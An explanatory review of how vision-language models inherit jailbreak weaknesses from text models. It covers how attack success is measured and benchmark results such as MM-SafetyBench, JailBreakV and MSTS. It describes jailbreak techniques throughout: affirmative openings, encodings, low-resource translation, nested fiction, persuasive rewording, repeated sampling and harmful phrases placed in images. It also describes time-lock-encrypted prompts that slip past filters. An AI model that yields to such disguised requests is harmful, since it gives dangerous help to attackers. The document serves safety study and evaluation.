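# Misusing vision-language models through text instructions and questions, and why text-only models share the problem

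## How a vision-language model reads an image and a question, and what counts as misuse

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read documents, describe photographs and answer written questions about a picture, which researchers call visual question answering. Developers usually build a vision-language model on top of a language model that they first train on text. This language model, called the language backbone, writes the answer.

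Users can word requests so that text-only language models produce harmful or biased material, a well-known weakness. *Rephrase, Augment, Reason* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2023), a paper about rewriting questions to make them easier for models to answer, claims in its ethics statement that vision-language models share this weakness. It argues that users can misuse these models in a similar way, through targeted instructions or questions, because they build on language models.

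They did not test this experimentally. For the idea that people can misuse instructions, on purpose or not, they cited *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). *Ethical and social risks* supports only the text half of the claim, because it leaves out models that combine language with vision. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, thought several of their insights would carry over to such models, but that these models needed their own risk assessment. The step from text to images therefore rests on the argument from design, which can be judged only by someone who knows how the models are designed.

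### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose someone photographs the label on a box of painkillers and types, "How many tablets can an adult take in a day?" The model's image encoder, a neural network, first divides the photo into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). One vector may represent part of a digit and another blank cardboard.

The language backbone cannot use these vectors as they stand. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents every token as a vector of a fixed length. A projection layer converts the image vectors to that format. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this with a single matrix when they built LLaVA, an early open vision-language model:

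H = W · g(x_image)

Here g is the image encoder, W is the matrix that training adjusts, and H is a sequence of vectors, each as long as the vector for a word. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) therefore calls them "visual words". The typed question becomes ordinary word vectors, and the backbone receives the image and question as one sequence.

Later models add to this design but keep the steps in the same order. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model with an encoder, a two-layer projection that compresses each block of four neighbouring image vectors into one token, and a Qwen3 language model. Image features from three depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model.

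The backbone then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question, the image and whatever it has written so far. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, give the probability of a whole answer as the product over these steps:

p(y | x_text, x_image) = ∏ p(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), x_text, x_image), for i = 1 to n

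The answer y has n tokens, and y_i is the token at position i. If the backbone gives "Eight" a probability of 0.9 and then "tablets" a probability of 0.8, the two-word answer has a probability of 0.72. Software usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same photo and question can produce different answers. The formula does not separate commands from material to be read, because the typed question and the words printed on the box both sit to the right of the bar.

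The model may misread the box. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested four models on product photos taken by blind and low-vision people. On the 1,130 low-quality photos, the best model identified 74.9% of the products and the weakest 36.1%. Misreading a dose on a blurred label could hurt someone badly, but it is an error rather than misuse because nobody steered the model toward it.

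The largest developers have since moved away from attaching an encoder to a finished text model. According to *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to cover 2026, the current GPT, Gemini and Claude families each pretrain one network on text, images and other media together, and in such designs the separate projection shrinks or disappears. Parts of the old pipeline can remain. Qwen3.5 learned from text, images and video together, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), it still has an encoder that turns pictures into tokens and inserts them into the stream of text. The argument of Prasad and colleagues fits the older design best, because the backbone in that design keeps everything it gained from text training, including its weaknesses. "Built on a language model" is a less accurate description of a model that learned from pictures and text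 together from the start, and results from LLaVA and its relatives are weaker evidence about such a model.

### Instruction tuning, safety training and refusal

Pretraining on text teaches a model to continue text. Given the question about tablets, such a model might well add a second question instead of answering, since lists of questions are common on the web. To correct this, developers use instruction tuning. They collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to lower the loss, which is the negative sum of log p(y_i | …) over the tokens of the good answer. The loss is small when the model gives those tokens a high probability.

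Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. First they held the encoder and the backbone fixed and trained only the matrix W on 595,000 captioned images, so that the backbone could use the image vectors. Then they trained W and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. A text-only version of GPT-4 had generated these examples from the pictures' captions and the coordinates of the objects in them. The Qwen Team followed a similar order on a far larger scale, training the projection alone on about 67 billion tokens and then all the parts together on roughly a trillion. They mixed in text-only data to preserve the backbone's language ability.

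Developers use the same methods for safety training. They pair harmful requests with refusals, short answers that decline to help, and train the model on the pairs. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Li and colleagues find that developers have carried this approach over from text models to vision-language models, where it is harder because the score must also distinguish an answer that the picture supports from one that merely sounds right.

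In the formula, a refusal is one more string of tokens whose probability depends on the input. Safety training raises that probability for inputs that resemble the training examples, which makes a harmful answer less likely but still possible. Chakraborty and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, warn that any method that only weakens unwanted behaviour leaves the model able to produce it.

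### Who intends the harm

People use the word misuse for quite different situations, and the simplest way to sort them is to ask who wants the harmful answer.

If a user submits the same photo of the painkillers and asks outright how to poison a relative with them, the request is plainly malicious. Safety training directly targets this case, and the model fails if it helps.

The same user may expect a refusal and disguise the request to get around it, which is called a jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak attack as a transformation that turns a harmful prompt P into a new prompt P′. This definition is useful because testers can send P unchanged as a baseline and see how much the disguise adds.

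In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts an instruction into material that the model will read, such as a document or a sticker on the box, and the model follows it as though the user or the developer had given it. The user who asks the question is blameless and a likely victim.

Harm can also happen when nobody intends it. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "What is a family?" and gets the answer that a family is a man and a woman who marry and have children. This definition excludes single parents and same-sex couples. Similarly, a user could show a model a picture of a hand holding the box of tablets, ask what job the patient probably has, and get a guess based on skin colour.

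Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from conversation with human-like systems; and harms from automation, unequal access and environmental cost. The scheme separates malicious uses from discrimination by their cause. Fraud, disinformation and code for cyberattacks result from people setting out to do damage, whereas an ordinary question can bring out discriminatory answers because the model faithfully reproduces its training text, including the prejudices in it. Some of this bias is visible only across many answers, as when a model makes the villain male in every story it writes. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of many such classifications, used a later version of the scheme as a starting framework, partly because it was among the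 most cited.

The ethics statement of Prasad and colleagues covers most of these cases with the words "intentionally or unintentionally". That phrase only loosely fits the innocent question, since the person who asks it isn't misusing anything. It also obscures the fact that the cases need different remedies. A model should refuse to help a would-be poisoner, but a refusal is useless to somebody who asks what a family is, so a model with excellent safety training could still give that person a biased answer. We can learn little about one of these cases from evidence about another.

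### How researchers count successful attacks

The standard measure for malicious requests and jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer. The judge of what counts as harmful may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model given written criteria. When testers allow several tries per request, they commonly count the request as a success if any answer is judged harmful.

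The measured compliance rate depends partly on the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, in which models from 2023 had complied with 31% to 52% of the plain requests. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, but a model that answered them was still scored as unsafe. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

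The choice of judge can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small text-only models, Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B from 2023 and Qwen3-8B from 2025, using 50 requests and three judges. The table gives attack success rates for three of the jailbreaks, averaged over the models, and for a separate test that sent Llama 2 each undisguised request 100 times. The number of tries differs between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

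| What the testers did | Judge: search for refusal phrases | Judge: trained classifier | Judge: language model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated the request into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrapped the request in nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Reworded the request persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated the plain request 100 times (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

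Translation ranks first of the eight jailbreaks under two of the judges and last under the third. They disagree because many of the answers neither refuse the request nor help with it. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The judges also can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because the classifier passes many translated answers but none of the fictional ones. The study is small and had no independent labels to show which judge was right.

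A judge can also distort a comparison between two models that are equally unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Let α be 50% for both models. A judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on one model will report 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other, it will report 46%. It is right four times out of five on each model, and the gap of 14 points is entirely its own doing.

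The number of tries also matters. If each independent try yields a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of at least one in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, in which one attack scored 89% with 392 answers per request to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with only one.

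Repeating a harmful request can work without a jailbreak. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, all three judges found that Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 plain requests on a single try. After 100 tries at an ordinary randomness setting, the language-model judge found a harmful answer to half of them, and an informal check by hand put the share near 42%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers counted as harmful may be incoherent text that the judge misclassified. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

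Tests of vision-language models can go wrong in the same ways. On one set of text prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, scored 16.2% when Chakraborty and colleagues used a safety classifier as judge and 48.4% when they searched for refusal phrases. To measure what a picture adds to an attack, testers have to give the same model the same requests with and without the picture, and allow the same number of tries in both cases. They should also check that the judge errs equally often on both sets of answers, because a judge that misreads answers about pictures more often can produce a difference that isn't real.

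## Arguments from design: why the language model passes its weakness on

Prasad and colleagues argue from three facts about the language backbone. It writes the whole answer, it responds to the typed text and the projected image together, and its refusals are learned tendencies that nothing in the network enforces. So if some wording gets a harmful answer from the backbone alone, a user can type the same wording into the vision-language model, where it reaches the same network.

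How strictly this argument holds depends on whether the developers retrained the backbone. If they left its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, a prompt without an image produces exactly the same probabilities as before, and every weakness to text carries over. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that early vision-language models often left the backbone unchanged but struggled with visual tasks, so later developers retrained it as well. Retraining may repair a weakness or create a new one, so the argument gives good reason to expect shared weaknesses in a retrained backbone but doesn't prove them. We also can't infer from it whether adding an image makes a harmful answer more or less likely.

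Some models learn from images and text together from the start, a method that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes as native multimodal pre-training. The inheritance step of the argument fails for these models because they have no finished text model to inherit from, but the other steps still hold.

Such a model may still have the same weaknesses as text-only models, because it learned from much the same text. The model in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) has no pretrained image encoder, but its training data included 250 billion tokens of text from web pages, books and papers, alongside 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Learning from similar text makes similar weaknesses likely, but it gives less reason to expect that a particular prompt that works on a text-only model will also work on this one.

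Developers also have technical reasons to move away from the older design. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in a separate image encoder. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) compares adding images early in training with adding them late. Adding them late hurts performance on text by about the same amount at every model size. It helps performance on images, but that benefit halves each time the number of parameters quadruples. Developers of the largest models therefore have the most reason to add images early.

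### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The inheritance argument assumes that the backbone has a weakness to pass on. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the best-known account of where that weakness comes from in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two causes and used them to design jailbreaks for the text-only models of that year.

Wei and colleagues called one cause of this weakness competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For instance, a user can ask the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because the request for the phrase looks harmless, and it is then less likely to refuse because refusals rarely follow such openings in ordinary text. When Wei and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, they got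 harmful answers to 7. When they replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting, they got 2.

The conflict is visible in what training maximises. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, the quantity was roughly

reward − λ × (distance from the original model) + μ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

where λ and μ set the weight of each term. The reward favours answers that people prefer, including refusals where they are appropriate. The other two terms keep the model close to what it learned from raw text, so even safety training involves a trade-off. Better methods can't remove that trade-off entirely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that any method can reach for a given distance from the original model, and finds that a simple method, drawing several answers and keeping the best, already comes close to it. This limit concerns average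 reward and doesn't identify the prompts on which a model will fail.

Pictures can create the same conflict. Training in visual question answering rewards a model for describing the picture and answering fully, which conflicts with refusing harmful questions about it. Lee and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 2 Chat 7B, a 2023 text model with extensive safety training. They used LLaVA's training data to teach the model to handle images, after removing every item that their classifiers flagged as unsafe. Its attack success rate on text prompts rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 68% to 19.6%.

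Forgetting could also explain this, since the filtered data gave the model few harmful requests to practise refusing. But when Lee and colleagues added safety training afterwards, attack success fell below 1% on both text and image tests, while refusals of the harmless questions rose back to 73.2% and average accuracy on visual tasks dropped from 64% to 42%. They concluded that the goals of visual training and safety training diverge. The result fits the competing-objectives explanation fairly well, though it comes from one small model and one order of training.

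The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote their 32 requests in a standard computer encoding and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 and Claude v1.3 to 12. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only one, because it usually couldn't understand the request. That protection disappears once the model improves enough to understand.

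Images widen the mismatch because, as *SafeGRPO* (2025) notes, developers have done most of their safety training on text. Once a vision-language model can read handwriting, for example, it needs to have learned to refuse harmful handwritten requests, which it was safe from before only because it couldn't read them. *ReFrame* (2026) stresses the further difficulty that harm may depend on the combination of image and text. A question about opening a lock and a photo of a front door are each ordinary, but together they may be a request for help breaking into somebody's house.

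Lee and colleagues also trained a vision-language model on examples of safer and less safe answers to text prompts. Attack success fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on images. Training on examples with images brought both below 20%. Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern, but the examples with images also worked better on plain text, so they may simply have been better data. *Text2VLM* (2025) likewise reports that models from the LLaVA and VILA families refused harmful requests less often when part of the request was in an image, most clearly on medical questions. On its other test sets, the models often failed to refuse even the text versions.

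Researchers still treat the two causes as a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they said their confirmation was only indirect. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both causes to text-only and vision-language models, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a "prominent hypothesis" and says that why safeguards fail remains poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from tests that combined several disguises.

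If the hypothesis is right, larger models won't solve the problem by themselves. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to maximise, and a more capable model lets users put a request in more forms. Patching one form at a time also has limits. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' tests, but for each of the 32 requests at least one of their other jailbreaks worked. They argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which for a vision-language model would mean mechanisms that understand pictures as well as the model does.

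### Why a rare behaviour can become likely

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument, which doesn't depend on any particular disguise. They treat a language model as a mixture of two modes:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is a mode that produces bad sentences, P₊ is a well-behaved mode, and α is the weight of the bad mode before any prompt. The two modes might correspond to hateful and polite writers in the training text. Safety training makes α small.

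A prompt then changes the weights. If the bad mode would have been likelier than the good one to produce the words of the prompt, those words count as evidence for the bad mode, and its odds rise:

new odds = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

Suppose α is 1%, so the odds of the bad mode are 1 to 99, and suppose the bad mode is three times as likely as the good one to produce each sentence the user types. Each sentence then triples the odds. Over the first four sentences, the probability of the bad mode rises from 1% to about 3%, 8%, 21% and 45%. After the fifth, the odds are 3⁵ to 99, or 243 to 99, and the probability is 243/342, or about 71%.

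Lowering α helps less than one might expect. If safety training cut it from 1% to one in a million, the user would need 14 sentences instead of five to pass 71%. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues has the same form. It guarantees that a misleading prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is how closely the whole model must match the bad mode, and β is a lower limit on the evidence an average sentence supplies. In the toy case β is log 3, or about 1.1. Having the model write n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β to the prompt's length, or about four sentences for 100 answers. Wolf and colleagues find the formula somewhat reassuring because a better-behaved model requires a longer prompt and a developer can limit prompt length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals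 also count as evidence for the good mode, so the user has to type more to overcome them.

The theorem requires a distinct bad mode whose sentences score badly on average after every possible prompt. Text drawn from that mode must also keep supplying evidence, however long the prompt becomes. The theorem further assumes that every sentence has a true score for how good or bad it is, and that the model's weights stay fixed during use. People often leave out these conditions and shorten the theorem to the claim that some prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability.

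Real models may violate these assumptions. A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, but that doesn't mean it contains a stable bad mode that could take over. Each new sentence may also add less evidence than the last. If five sentences multiply the odds by 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, the probability of the bad mode reaches only about 11%. Wolf and colleagues show that a similar result still holds if the evidence weakens slowly enough. A model trained on conversations may also treat hostile text as information about the user instead of a style to continue, so a more hostile prompt could make it more likely to refuse.

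Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, a text-only model from 2023. They couldn't extract a bad mode from it, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's sentences as prompts for the original. The original's behaviour turned bad after a few sentences, roughly as many as they had estimated, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The mechanism can therefore work in a real model. But the behaviours they tested were a lack of agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from complying with a request for help with poisoning. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, which can be bad without being a set of usable instructions.

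Their paper doesn't deal with images. One way to extend it is to hold the picture fixed and let α be the weight of the bad mode after the model has received the picture. If a picture multiplied the odds of the bad mode by nine, three typed sentences would have the same effect as five without the picture. A picture could just as well lower the odds, and the theorem doesn't determine which is more common.

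### Limits on filtering

A developer who can't make the model reliable can add one filter to check prompts and another to check answers. Several theoretical results suggest that no filter can be perfect.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, to language models. The theorem implies that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. A filter for a model that reads and writes code faces the same problem. The theorem assumes idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly cover real computers, but Glukhov and colleagues point to virus detection as evidence that the task is hard in practice too.

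Their other proof concerns filters that check only answers. Suppose a user has a private code in which a soup recipe stands for instructions for a weapon, and the model can write in that code. If the filter must block anything that could be forbidden text in code, it has to block the recipe and, by the same reasoning, every other answer. Such a filter can allow everything or nothing. The proof needs a model that can carry out any coding scheme correctly, which the models of 2023 often couldn't do without tools. It also counts every possible code as a threat, a standard that no real filter tries to meet.

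Splitting up a task is a more practical worry. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who asks for several harmless pieces of software in separate conversations and assembles them into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each answer is acceptable by itself, so a filter that checks one answer at a time blocks none of them. The user must know how the pieces fit together, which rules out many of the people who would most need the help. A request split between a picture and a question is easier to catch, because both parts arrive together and a filter that understands images can check them as a whole.

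Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that a prompt filter can fail when it is much faster than the model it protects. Their proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the work by dividing 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculating 2⁴, which is 16. When the numbers are enormous and there are very many squarings, the puzzle's maker can still use the shortcut, but everyone else has to do all the squarings in order.

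The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using as the key the solution to a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter doesn't run long enough to solve. A text generator makes random choices when it picks words. Encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of those choices, and the resulting prompt looks innocent. The model recovers the encrypted text from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out, while the filter can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. A related proof covers filters on answers, including filters that run for longer than the model.

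These proofs show that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues built theirs to prove it. They admit that its behaviour is contrived but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real, citing a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered theoretical. They conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters outside the model. This conclusion is stronger than what they proved, because a filter that fails on one specially built model may work well on the models people use.

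Filters in use are imperfect but useful. The largest filter in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which handles both text and images, had an average F1 score of 79.7% on seven tests with images and 83.7% on four tests with text alone. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful. Someone who keeps rewording a request may get past a filter more often than these averages suggest.

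The best reply to the impossibility proofs is that a defence only has to make misuse difficult. Glukhov and colleagues themselves agree. They want developers to treat misuse as a security problem by limiting what untrusted users and inputs can do, monitoring users, and adding filters that make attacks harder. Suppose each try at a harmful request succeeds 10% of the time, and a filter stops nine out of ten of those successes. A user with unlimited tries will still succeed eventually. But if the provider closes the account after 20 tries, the filter cuts the chance of at least one success from 88% to 18%, assuming the tries are independent.

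The reply is weaker when attackers can reuse a method. One person may spend weeks finding a jailbreak, but once it is published, others can use it with almost no effort. Wei and colleagues found a single method that worked on 30 of their 32 requests to GPT-4. How much harder a filter makes misuse therefore depends on how quickly the provider notices and blocks new methods. Account limits also have no effect on a model that people can download and run themselves.

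### Why these arguments give no failure rate

The share of requests that end in a harmful answer depends on what people ask:

failure rate = Σ q(x) × h(x)

Here q(x) is how often users send the prompt x, h(x) is the probability that the model answers it harmfully, and the sum runs over all prompts. Wolf and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, h(x) is high for some x. Ball and colleagues construct a model for which a filter can't pick out such prompts. Neither result covers q(x), so the same theorem can hold for a model that fails once in ten requests and one that fails once in ten million. Similarly, the inheritance argument gives a reason to think that a prompt that works on the backbone may also work on the vision-language model, but only measurements can show how often it does.

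## Experiments that put the same request with and without an image

When testers send a model the same harmful requests with and without pictures, they can put a number on what the pictures change. Suppose they have n pairs of prompts. In b pairs only the version with a picture gets a harmful answer, and in c pairs only the text version does. Then

effect of the picture = (b − c) / n

Pairs in which both versions work, or neither does, cancel out. With 400 pairs, b = 40 and c = 40 give an effect of zero, even though the picture changed the outcome of 80 requests. Published results usually give only the two overall rates, and readers can't calculate b and c from those.

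Four studies from 2023 to 2026 compared responses to the same request with and without an image. All of them got harmful answers from vision-language models, but their results differ on whether an image makes such answers more or less likely.

### Relevant and irrelevant pictures

Xin Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest of the four experiments in *MM-SafetyBench*. They sent LLaVA-1.5 300 harmful questions from three areas, pairing each question once with a relevant picture found through Google Images and once with a random picture from LLaVA's training data. A question about bombs could come with a photo of a bomb or with a street scene. Because the wording of each question stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of the choice of picture, but it doesn't test the effect of having no picture.

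With irrelevant pictures, the model gave harmful answers to about 5.1% of the questions about illegal activities and 2.3% of those involving hate speech. Relevant pictures raised the rate sharply in all three areas. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relevant picture activates the part of the model that links vision to language, which developers usually train without safety examples. When the picture is irrelevant, they think the language backbone determines the response, and it refuses. This test looked only at the model's answers, so it did not check that explanation directly.

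They then built a larger test of 1,680 questions in 13 areas, with three pictures for each question. GPT-4 wrote the questions and helped judge the answers. This time they also changed the wording, moving the key phrase of each question from the text into the picture. The results therefore combine the effects of adding a picture and rewording the question.

Averaged over the 13 areas, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 41% of the questions in plain text, 45% with a computer-generated picture of the key phrase, and 72% with a picture of the phrase written out. Five of the areas cover politics, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, where the test counts an ordinary answer as a failure. The model already failed on 88% of those questions in plain text, so adding a picture could not raise the rate much. In the other eight areas, which include fraud, malware and physical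 harm, the averages were 11% in plain text, 16% with a generated picture, and 55% with a picture of the written phrase.

The two kinds of picture came with the same reworded question, so the gap between 16% and 55% must come from the pictures. One likely reason is that written words specify exactly what the question refers to, whereas a generated picture can be ambiguous. In two of the eight areas, the generated pictures even lowered the rate, from 26% to 20% for malware and from 19% to 12% for pornography.

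### Jailbreaks that had worked on text-only models

*JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether jailbreaks that work on text-only models also work on vision-language models, which is close to a direct test of the inheritance argument.

Researchers made 89,940 jailbreak prompts from 2,000 harmful requests and tried them on eight text-only models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts that had worked on the most models and paired each with four pictures: a blank one, random noise, a natural photograph, and a generated picture related to the prompt. They sent the 20,000 pairs to ten open vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, and 50.5% of the answers were harmful.

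Luo and colleagues also sent the 5,000 prompts to the language backbones without pictures. The table compares the two results for eight of the ten models. It leaves out the other two because the backbones tested were different versions from those in the vision-language models. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates across the four kinds of picture.

| Language backbone | Attack success rate, backbone alone | Vision-language model | Attack success rate with pictures |
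|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92.7% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9–63.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.7% | InstructBLIP-7B | 26.7–32.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 84.0% | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 64.8–66.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 84.0% | InstructBLIP-13B | 51.6–57.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 74.8% | OmniLMM-12B | 73.1–76.6% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 74.8% | InfiMM-Zephyr-7B | 67.8–72.2% |
| InternLM2-7B | 59.7% | InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B | 48.0–52.2% |
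| phi-2 | 50.6% | Bunny-v1 | 46.2–49.1% |

Every vision-language model in the table was vulnerable to many of the prompts, as we would expect from the inheritance argument. But the backbone alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is. The same prompts worked about twice as often on LLaVA-1.5-7B as on InstructBLIP-7B, though both use Vicuna-7B. We can't tell why from this comparison, because each finished model differs from the backbone in its training and was also given a picture.

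The way Luo and colleagues chose the prompts also affects the comparison. They tried the candidates on eight models, including Vicuna-7B, so its 92.7% is partly a result of the selection. The drop from backbone to vision-language model is smaller for Vicuna-13B, Zephyr and InternLM2, which were not among the eight, and there is hardly any for OmniLMM-12B.

Using Llama Guard both to pick the prompts and to score the final answers adds to the problem. If a prompt tends to produce harmless answers that Llama Guard wrongly flags, that prompt would pass the selection and then wrongly count as a success in the final scoring.

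Luo and colleagues concluded that these jailbreaks work regardless of the image, since success rates varied little across the four kinds of picture. That holds for the prompts they call templates, which insert the request into a fixed text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, templates succeeded between 62% and 65% of the time with every kind of picture. The picture made more difference for two other kinds of prompt. Prompts that reword the request persuasively worked 26.3% of the time with natural photographs and 36.3% with generated pictures. For prompts that disguise the request in indirect language or reasoning, which they label "logic", the rate rose from 54.1% to 67.6%.

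The overall figures don't show this because nearly all the prompts are templates. The published percentages are consistent with a set of about 4,580 templates, 342 persuasive prompts and only 74 logic prompts. On those counts, the rise for logic prompts is ten prompts, from 40 to 50, and could be partly due to chance. The rise for persuasive prompts is 34 out of 342, which is harder to attribute to chance. The claim that the picture doesn't matter is therefore too strong, but a relevant picture doesn't always help the attacker most. On InstructBLIP-7B, persuasive prompts worked 33% of the time with natural photographs, 44% with generated pictures and 54% with random noise.

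Luo and colleagues also reported that text jailbreaks succeeded more often than attacks that rely on the image, none of which had an average success rate above 30%. The comparison is unfair because they chose the text jailbreaks for their success and describe no such selection for the image attacks. The same image attack can also score very differently in another test. They used the MM-SafetyBench method that combines a generated picture with a written phrase, and it succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B 20% of the time. In MM-SafetyBench itself, the same method succeeded against that model 72% of the time, or 56% in the eight plainly harmful areas alone. The two tests used different questions and judges, and those differences were evidently large enough to obscure most of what the tests were trying to measure.

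### Requests that are dangerous only in combination

In many tests, the text alone reveals the danger shown in the image, so the model can refuse without looking at the picture. This flaw is called visual leakage. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by using prompts in which the danger appears only when the model combines the text and the image. One example shows a bottle of bleach and asks whether to drink all of it.

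They wrote 200 short phrases by hand, covering 40 kinds of hazard, and found a simple photograph for each phrase. They then put every phrase in two forms, one asking for advice and one announcing an intention, which made 400 prompts. For each prompt they also wrote a text-only equivalent that names what the photograph shows.

Researchers tested ten models from 2024 on the prompts with pictures. Two researchers read each of the 4,000 answers, and they agreed on whether it was safe in 97.4% of cases. They counted an answer as unsafe only if it encouraged the dangerous act or helped with it. xGen-MM did worst, giving unsafe answers to 14.0% of the prompts, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

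Röttger and colleagues call an answer safe by accident when it is harmless but the model did not recognise the danger. For example, when a user showed xGen-MM a picture of dishwasher tablets and said they planned to eat them, the model replied that it had no information about what the user was going to eat. The category covers misunderstandings, requests for clarification, bare descriptions of the picture and nonsense. Answers that warn the user, refuse, or list safety considerations are safe by design.

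The distinction changes how the models compare. Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 both gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts, but 53% of Qwen's answers were safe by accident, compared with 9% of MiniCPM's. Without those answers, the unsafe share is about 16% for Qwen (7.3 out of 47) and about 8% for MiniCPM (7.3 out of 91). As with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the encoded requests, a more capable version of Qwen could lose this accidental protection.

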